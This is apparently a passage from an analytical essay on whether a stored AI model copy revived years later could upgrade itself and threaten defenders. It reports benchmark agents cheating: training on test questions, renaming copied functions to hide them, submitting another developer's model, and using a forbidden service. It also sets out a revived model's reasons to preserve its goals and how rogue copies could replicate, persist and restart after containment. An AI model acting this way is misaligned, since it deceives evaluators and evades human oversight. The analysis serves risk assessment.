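Most agents, given ten hours, did no better than a prompt with a few examples. The comparison is imperfect because that prompt also left out the chat format used in the other tests. But it suggests that much of the agents' gain came from getting the base models to answer in the right form. One base model had scored 8.5 percent on a science test where random guessing would score 25 percent. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

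A dormant copy that had already been post-trained couldn't gain those points again. *PostTrainBench* therefore provides evidence about whether an agent can carry out an upgrade, but little evidence about how large the upgrade would be.

The human developers had far more computation than the agents, often thousands of chip-hours, but they were building general assistants, while an agent could put all its effort into one test. On a few tests, this was enough for an agent to beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma's score on tool calls to 89 percent, while Google's own version scored 67. An agent also beat the developers of SmolLM3 on the same test, by 91 to 84 percent, and beat Google's version of Gemma on science questions, by 33 to 31.

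Agents have improved quickly since then. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best score of 27.9 percent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 39.0 percent for a specialised system built around GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The higher score is still well short of the human teams' 51.1 percent, but it closes more than half of the gap between them and the base models, which scored 7.5 percent.

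### Agents that cheated

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. An AI judge reviewed each run's code and data, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. In one set of tests, the judge flagged five agents for using test material, 23 times in total. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original results, had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs.

MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions of the science test into its training data, repeated ten times. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training examples and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to see. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own.

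GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the tool-call test, apparently because the public dataset labels its test questions as training data. The 89 percent result came from the same agent on the same test. The judge presumably cleared that run, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes.

In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's service to generate training data. About seven hours in, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window by then.

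An agent asked to upgrade an old model could improve it only on the test the agent knew about. This risk applies both to a revived model that delegates the work and to an assessor who uses agents to estimate how far a stored model can improve. The assessor should therefore base the final score on questions the agents never had access to.

### Could an obsolete model do the work?

The results for weaker agents suggest that an old model might fail completely. Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Max and GLM-4.7 came out between September and December 2025, and on average none improved the base models. Many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model. All three score about 145 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with about 155 for Opus 4.6, a difference of about nine months at the recent rate of progress.

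The failures were not all due to the models, though. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking ran in OpenCode, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored only 7.7 percent, compared with 19.7 percent in OpenAI's own harness. Later researchers published tools made specifically for this kind of work, and the same models did much better with them:

| Model doing the training | In a general-purpose harness | With a later specialised tool |
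|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 7.5% | 33.4% (*ANDES*) |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 26.9% (*AutoTrainess*) |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.7% | 39.0% (*TrainExplorer*) |

*ANDES* (2026) describes a custom harness and a tool that helps the agent generate training data. With them, GLM-4.7 went from achieving nothing to scoring slightly higher than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did in Claude Code. Most of this improvement came from tool calls, where GLM-4.7 scored 86 percent and Opus 47. Opus was still well ahead on competition mathematics and creative writing. The data tool does part of the work that the benchmark was designed to test, so the result is much better evidence of what a model can do with good help than of its own skill as a researcher.

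*AutoTrainess*, which gives the agent structured interfaces that incorporate human training experience, produced a narrower gain. GPT-5.4's score on tool calls rose from 24 to 97 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall improvement, but its score on creative writing fell by half.

*TrainExplorer* is the closest of the three to what a revived model would need, because it draws on published research. It indexes more than 300 papers on training methods so that an agent can look up the ones relevant to its task. One agent then proposes a single change to the training process, another makes it, and a third compares the results before and after. In a test on one small base model, the system scored 37.8 percent with the planning stage that uses these papers and 32.5 percent without that stage. A model stored in 2026 could benefit in the same way from papers written in 2030, if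 it could understand them.

GLM-4.7 was only about six months old when *ANDES* appeared, so these results can't show whether tools from 2031 would suit a model from 2026. The base models were also tiny, and nobody has published a comparable test of an agent upgrading a model its own size. That work would involve a hundred or more chips, and a mistake could waste days of expensive computing time.

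A model from the GPT-4 generation probably couldn't manage its own upgrade, even with good tools, since METR's GPT-4 agents stopped making progress after 500,000 tokens on much simpler tasks. A leading model stored in late 2026 would have a better chance, because it could already fine-tune small models and would have better instructions and tools when it was restarted. Its work might fall short of 2031 standards, but it wouldn't need to meet them, since an ordinary fine-tuning job doesn't get harder as engineers get better.

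### Why not use a newer model?

Few people would have a reason to upgrade an old model, even if they could. A criminal who wants an AI system for hacking can download a recent open-weight model for free and apply the same published tools to it. If that model is already better than the upgraded old one, upgrading the old one is a waste of effort.

The strength of this objection depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about that far apart.

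The lag may be longer for hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as models from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of 6 to 7 months on Epoch's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

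These figures can understate how far the open models lag when the best closed models have just improved sharply. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint test by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its estimate may slightly overstate the lag.

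Even if free models lagged a year behind the leading closed ones, that would be short compared with the time a dormant copy might spend in storage. If the present lag continues, a free model will match a leading closed model stored in October 2026 by about the middle of 2027, and by October 2031 the best free model will be about four and a half years ahead of it. DeepSeek's work on V3 nearly made up for only one year of progress, and that year was unusually favourable.

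The newer model would probably be cheaper to run, too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. The old model would still need a cluster of chips. AISI compared Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that performed about as well on the short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28 at advertised prices, although those prices also depend on each company's desired profit.

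The objection is therefore convincing for anyone who only wants a capable system. It would be weaker if the supply of new open models stopped. For example, if governments banned their release in 2027 and limited the spread of existing ones, an escaped copy of a strong closed model from 2026 could be among the best systems available to someone with no legal access to a better one. People might also run an old model for another reason, or without choosing carefully. A researcher might restart one to study it, or a company might find one in an archive and not know why its developer withdrew it.

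### When the old model's goals are the point

A newer model is no substitute for someone who wants the old model's particular goals pursued. That might be a person who deliberately trained a hidden loyalty into the old model, a person who came to agree with its aims, or another AI system that shares them. The clearest case is the revived model itself. If it has lasting goals of its own, a stronger model with different goals won't necessarily advance them and might work against them, so the revived model would have a reason to upgrade itself however far behind it was.

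That reason applies to upgrades that keep the model's goals intact, which retraining might not do. AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek's reasoning training also affected how its models responded to such requests, though that wasn't its purpose. Neither case shows that ordinary fine-tuning would change a model's goals, because refusing a request is a much simpler tendency than pursuing a goal over months, but the model couldn't rule it out.

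Suppose the old model has a 2 percent chance of achieving its goal as it is, and a 10 percent chance after retraining if the goal survives. If a retrained version with a different goal would do nothing for the original goal, retraining is worthwhile only if the goal has more than a 20 percent chance of surviving. If a better harness alone would raise the old model's chance of success to 6 percent, the goal would need more than a 60 percent chance of surviving. The required chance would be higher still if a retrained version with a different goal might work against the original goal.

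The model could keep its original weights and test the retrained version before relying on it. But it would have to tell whether the retrained version has the goals it appears to have, a problem human developers have not solved. A retrained version with different goals might be able to produce exactly the behavior its predecessor expected.

A model that reasoned this way would prefer better prompts, tools and harnesses and more inference compute, because these don't change its weights. Even these upgrades carry some risk to anything the model keeps only in its notes or prompt, as the forgotten rule in *PostTrainBench* illustrates. For a model that upgrades itself, an assessor should therefore give more weight to the estimates for a strictly frozen model. But a real model might not be so careful, because it might not have stable goals or might not consider the danger. People who want only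 its abilities would also have no reason to be so cautious.

A revived model could also avoid retraining by setting the goals itself and delegating the difficult engineering to newer open-weight models. It would have to supervise systems more capable than itself, and might not be able to check their work. If it managed this, its danger would depend largely on what the newer models could do, and testing the old model alone would greatly underestimate that danger.

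## Comparing the upgraded model with its defenders

The revived copy has to operate alongside other people's newer models. The upgrade offsets the copy's age if it adds as much ability as new models have gained in the meantime. An assessor can check this by estimating how many months of progress the upgrade is worth.

### What an upgrade is worth in months

Compute-equivalent gain converts easily. Suppose developers use five times as much training computation each year, mainly by spending more, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective. Effective training compute then grows 15-fold a year, and an upgrade with a gain of G is worth

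12 × ln G / ln 15 months.

Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5 to 30. A gain of 5 is worth about 7 months, a gain of 20 about 13 months, and a gain of 30 only 15 months. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training is a gain of 10, which is worth 10 months.

Both growth rates are assumptions. A threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is the low end of the range that Barnett cites. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and 20-fold and 5-fold gains are worth about 11 and 6 months. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the high end of Barnett's range, a 20-fold gain is worth only 6 months.

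Slower spending has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, puts annual growth in compute spending at 4 times for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, though these figures probably cover more than training. If spending and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, a 20-fold gain is worth 16 months. The result depends on the logarithm of the growth rates, so it stays within a fairly narrow range even though those rates are very uncertain.

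The calculation probably overestimates the copy, because many of the largest gains apply only to a narrow range of tasks. New models may also improve faster than the 15-fold rate, which largely leaves out their gains from better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### The same calculation on other scales

Epoch AI's index includes the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the method behind the index uses no information about release dates or computation, so the yearly trend comes from the benchmark results alone. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

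GPT-4o scored 128.8 at its release in May 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 that December. The difference is about 14 points, or a year of progress at the present rate. It could be anywhere from 9 to 17 months, using opposite ends of the two models' 90 percent intervals. This counts as an upgrade only if both models are built on the same base model, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

Most of that doubt doesn't apply to DeepSeek's V3 series. V3 scored 133.1 and R1-0528, which apparently used the same base, scored 142.0, so five months of upgrades equaled nearly 8 months of progress. The upgrades brought the base almost level with o1, the best model when V3 was released. But by December 2025 the best score was 155.1, and R1-0528 trailed it by 13 points, a larger gap than the one between V3 and o1.

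The amount of improvement in a month can also vary widely between periods. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the step from GPT-4o to o1 would be worth more than two years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's run at the top of the index as a record. In Epoch AI's data, no model beat GPT-4's March 2023 score until the following February, and then by 0.3 points. A copy of GPT-4 stored on its release would hardly have fallen behind newer models in its first year. Epoch AI has since revised its statistical method, so the exact scores may shift.

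A third way to convert an upgrade into months of progress uses time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' time horizons on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget lengthened one recent model's time horizon sixfold. That is about 2.6 doublings, or 12 months of progress at the faster rate and 21 at the slower one.

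All three conversions equate a large upgrade to roughly a year of progress. Some of that agreement is luck, because the conversions cover different models, upgrades and tasks. Still, no single upgrade here comes close to making up for five years of progress.

### Defenders can upgrade too

These figures are break-even points that assume defenders don't upgrade their own models. An upgrade worth 13 months lets a 13-month-old copy match a new model used exactly as released. If defenders apply the same upgrade and gain just as much, the copy is 13 months behind again. If the upgrade has a gain of 20 on the copy and 5 on the new model, the copy gains a factor of 4 on the new model, or about 6 months.

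At one doubling every 4.7 months, AISI's larger token budget was worth about a year of progress to both the recent model and the leading models. The recent model started about 7 months behind the leaders and finished more than 8 months behind, so the upgrade did not narrow the gap.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper AI need not help weaker groups catch up. Let f(i, t) be the performance that an investment of i dollars in training can buy in year t. Better chips and algorithms mean that

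f(i, t + 1) > f(i, t).

A given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but anyone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could have trained a much better system.

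Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and the cost of reaching it falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it costs about $1.2 million, which many more groups can afford. By then, a company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $8.1 billion at the original prices. Large investors therefore encounter each new ability first, and usually have a more capable model by the time others reach it.

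Large companies have increased their investments faster than small ones and kept some of their best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues expect both to widen the large companies' lead.

A stored copy fits awkwardly into this model. Its holder has avoided the cost of training altogether, which is an extreme form of access. But cheaper training does not raise the copy's performance above what its developer paid for. The copy gets a performance effect only from upgrades that work on existing weights, whereas the defenders benefit from those upgrades, from cheaper training and from larger budgets.

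The leaders' advantage shrinks if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where systems reached 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve. Diminishing returns could also shrink the advantage, even without a ceiling. MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy, argues that "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones, because each extra dollar buys less improvement.

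If progress slows, being a few years old will matter less, though there will also be many cheap new models as capable as the copy. The index has shown no slowdown. But its steady gain of 14 points a year has required spending to multiply every year, so the trend is compatible with diminishing returns and could weaken if spending stopped growing.

### Which models gain more from upgrades

The gap between the copy and the defenders' models also depends on whether the same upgrade helps an old model more or less than a new one. The evidence is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a better harness helped weaker Qwen models more on routine software repair and stronger models more on open-ended work. Extra inference compute usually helps newer models more.

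A distinction from research on training may help to explain this. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that improve efficiency at every scale of computation from those that help mainly at large scale. Upgrades seem to divide in a similar way. A time limit that stops a command from hanging helps any model that fails to set one, while a system that lets an agent work for several days helps only a model that can use the time well.

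Upgrades that correct an old model's particular weaknesses tend to narrow the gap with newer models. Teaching an old model to format tool calls might add 20 points to its score, but would add nothing for a new model that already formats them correctly. Distillation also favours the old model, because the newest model has no stronger model to learn from. But these gains run out as the old model catches up. Even if it learns to imitate its teacher perfectly, it only matches the teacher, whose developer may have released a better model by then.

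Upgrades that give a model more freedom, more time or more tools tend to widen the gap and have no such limit. An assessor could reasonably assume that known upgrades favour the copy a little on routine tasks, and that five years of new upgrades will favour the defenders on long tasks that require judgement.

### Abilities that don't depend on being ahead

The test so far has been whether the upgraded model can match the defenders, which is the right test for a contest. Pilz and colleagues point out that in algorithmic trading, for example, even a small lead over a competitor can bring large rewards. An AI system hiding from a team that is searching for it is in a similar contest.

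But many harms need only a certain level of ability. If a computer's owner never installs the fix for a known flaw, exploiting that flaw takes the same ability in 2031 as in 2026, however good other people's models have become.

AISI has tested current models on simulated company networks that are small and undefended, with the model given access at the start. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A copy of either model, run in the same way, should do as well on the same network in five years. AISI cautions that the results don't show how well the models would do against real systems with working defences.

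Fraud may have a fixed threshold too, because its victims often use no AI defences. Epoch AI reports that US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from early Midjourney models about 71 percent of the time, but did so only 54 percent of the time, close to chance, for models released since 2025. Unless people learn to distrust images in general, an image generator from 2025 will probably fool an unaided person almost as well in 2031. This doesn't apply to a bank with a modern detector.

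Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest index scores. A rogue system that planned to pay for its computers by doing ordinary work might therefore fail today. An upgrade worth a year of progress could matter a great deal if it made an old copy good enough to earn money this way, even if the defenders had gained three years of progress.

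In a few areas, a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour attackers. If a copy has dangerous abilities in such a field, how far it lags behind the newest model is a poor measure of the risk.

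But defenders can raise the level of ability an attack requires by repairing the flaw it exploits, demanding stronger proof of identity or restricting access to a dangerous material. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leading developer's discovery of an ability and its wider spread the "critical period", and urge governments to use it to prepare. If a copy of a model has been dormant for five years, defenders have had five years to prepare. If the developer kept the weights, they can also study the same model with the latest upgrades applied.

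### Whether time favours a rogue system

A copy that could survive and spread might accumulate resources even if it weren't very capable. METR considered such a system in its 2024 analysis of rogue replication. Citing that work, Barnett describes models that might acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He notes that some models with these abilities might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm, but he thinks a catastrophically dangerous model with them could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

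In RepliBench, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues test four abilities a model needs to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting its weights out of the developer's systems, installing itself on new computers, and persisting there for a long time. They tested five leading models and found that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

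Time affects a dormant copy's four abilities differently. The copy no longer needs to escape from its developer. Installing software on a computer it already controls doesn't get much harder over the years, and better tools may make it easier. Obtaining resources gets harder if banks and cloud companies improve their checks. Whether the copy can persist depends almost entirely on how hard people look for it.

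*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post, argues that AI safety researchers neglect the threat of AI systems replicating and adapting by themselves, and that the world is approaching a point of no return. The author wants a nonproliferation treaty before AI systems gain this ability.

Sceptics reply that a rogue system's position would get worse over time. It would have to operate at the margins of society and keep evading the people who want to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies do, with far fewer chips. It would fall behind if it stayed small, but growing would mean spending more money and renting more computers, which would make it easier to detect. Companies and governments may also track powerful chips more closely as the chips become more important.

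The best reply to the sceptics is that a rogue system could survive more easily than it could keep up with its defenders. Police forces have often failed to eliminate criminal networks made up of small, separate groups, despite having far greater resources than the networks. Shutting down a rogue system everywhere would also require many countries to cooperate, and some might see little reason to act until it had done serious harm. A system that survived this way might control only a tiny share of the world's computers, but it could become more important if governments halted development of new models. The sceptics answer that governments able to enforce such a halt could also restrict rogue systems. That is probably true of large operations but less certain for small ones.

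Natural selection is another possible advantage for rogue systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that are better at evading detection or earning money will outcompete the rest. Selection requires differences between copies and many rounds of replication, so it can't begin while the model is a single file on a disk that nobody has restarted. It is also slower than the deliberate engineering behind new models.

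Cheaper hardware would help a revived copy more directly. Air and colleagues argue that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, widely available machines, where containment is much harder. A large copy's weights stay the same size while the computers people own become more powerful, so a model that needs a cluster of chips in 2026 might later run on much more ordinary equipment. Defenders would then have more places to search.

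Old malware shows that software can persist without keeping up with defenses. The Conficker worm was simple by later standards and could not adapt. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the main flaw it exploited. It infected millions of Windows computers, and hundreds of thousands still carried it more than a decade later, mostly because their owners had never updated or cleaned them.

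A group of security companies and other organisations largely prevented Conficker's makers from using the infected machines by registering or blocking the internet addresses that the worm used to fetch instructions. A revived AI system could look for another way to communicate, but it would be much larger and more conspicuous than a worm. Conficker is decent evidence that defenders leave old problems in place for years, but it does little to show that those problems grow into catastrophes.

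The timing of a dormant copy's restart could also matter more than its age. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing a rogue system from eliminating it. Containment might mean isolating a data centre, cutting network connections or, in the worst case, shutting off electricity. If defenders lift these restrictions before they have eliminated the system, it can start again under nearly the same conditions as before. He suggests that a capable system could prepare dormant copies in advance and have them restart once restrictions ease, using what it learned from the first attempt. This example is hypothetical and doesn't apply to a file forgotten on a disk, but it is a reason not to assume that a copy will restart when defenders are at their strongest.

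### How quickly defenders take up new models

Defenders range from an AI company with its own newest model to a small hospital with one overworked technician. The fastest are already using recent models. The *Epoch Brief* reports signs that AI is finding software vulnerabilities at scale, with a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos arrived. AISI says security teams have also reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

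Scale also helps fast defenders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a large company could defend against an equally capable model by running more copies of its own model or running them faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Most of that capacity belongs to companies and their customers, and a rogue system would struggle to obtain more than a small part of it.

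However, finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until someone installs the fix. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, yet it infected more than 200,000 computers. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but not the installation of fixes, owners who update slowly could become less safe, because an old model with a search tool can retrieve public disclosures of those flaws.

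Defenders also get access to upgraded models at different times. Developers restrict their strongest cyber models, and AISI expects those capabilities to spread only over time. A large bank may get such a model immediately, while a school waits for a cheap version. There is little good data on how long this takes for organisations in general. A lag of a few months seems reasonable for the best-equipped defenders, and Conficker and WannaCry make several years believable for the worst-equipped.

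### Copies one, three and five years old

A simple formula combines these estimates. Let A be the copy's age and u what its upgrades are worth. Let L be the age of the defenders' model and v what their own upgrades are worth, with everything in months of progress. If the copy matched the best model when it went into storage, its lead over the defenders is

u + L − A − v.

The table uses invented but fairly generous values. Every copy gets upgrades worth 12 months. Fast defenders use a model released 3 months ago and gain 6 months from upgrades. They gain less than the copy does because new models already include many of the upgrades. Slow defenders use a model released 2 years ago and don't upgrade it.

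| Age of the copy | Compared with itself when stored | Compared with the newest model as released | Compared with fast defenders | Compared with slow defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months ahead | level | 3 months behind | 24 months ahead |
| 3 years | 12 months ahead | 24 months behind | 27 months behind | level |
| 5 years | 12 months ahead | 48 months behind | 51 months behind | 24 months behind |

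Against fast defenders, only the one-year-old copy is close. The five-year-old copy would need upgrades worth 63 months to match them. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that is a 1.5-million-fold gain in effective compute, approximately, far above even the 45,000-fold gain that Lifland and colleagues' formula gave for all the published upgrades they combined. Matching slow defenders would take upgrades worth 36 months, or a gain of about 3,400-fold. That is less implausible, but still far more than anyone has demonstrated on one finished model.

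Assuming that every copy gains the same amount from upgrades probably understates what the oldest one could gain, since people will invent more upgrades in five years than in one. Doubling its gain to 24 months would leave it 39 months behind fast defenders and 12 behind slow ones. The age of the defenders' model matters just as much. If slow defenders used a four-year-old model, the five-year-old copy would match them with only 12 months of upgrades.

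The formula also counts a month of progress the same on every task. A copy 24 months ahead of a defender on the index might have no advantage against a system disconnected from the internet, while a copy 51 months behind could still succeed against an unmonitored target.

Which column matters depends on what the copy does. If it defrauds individuals or attacks a neglected network, it faces slow defenders or none, so the second column may be the most relevant. An operation large enough to threaten a country would bring in the fast defenders, namely intelligence agencies and the leading AI companies. An old copy might therefore cause local harm for a long time but be unable to expand without meeting opponents several years ahead of it.
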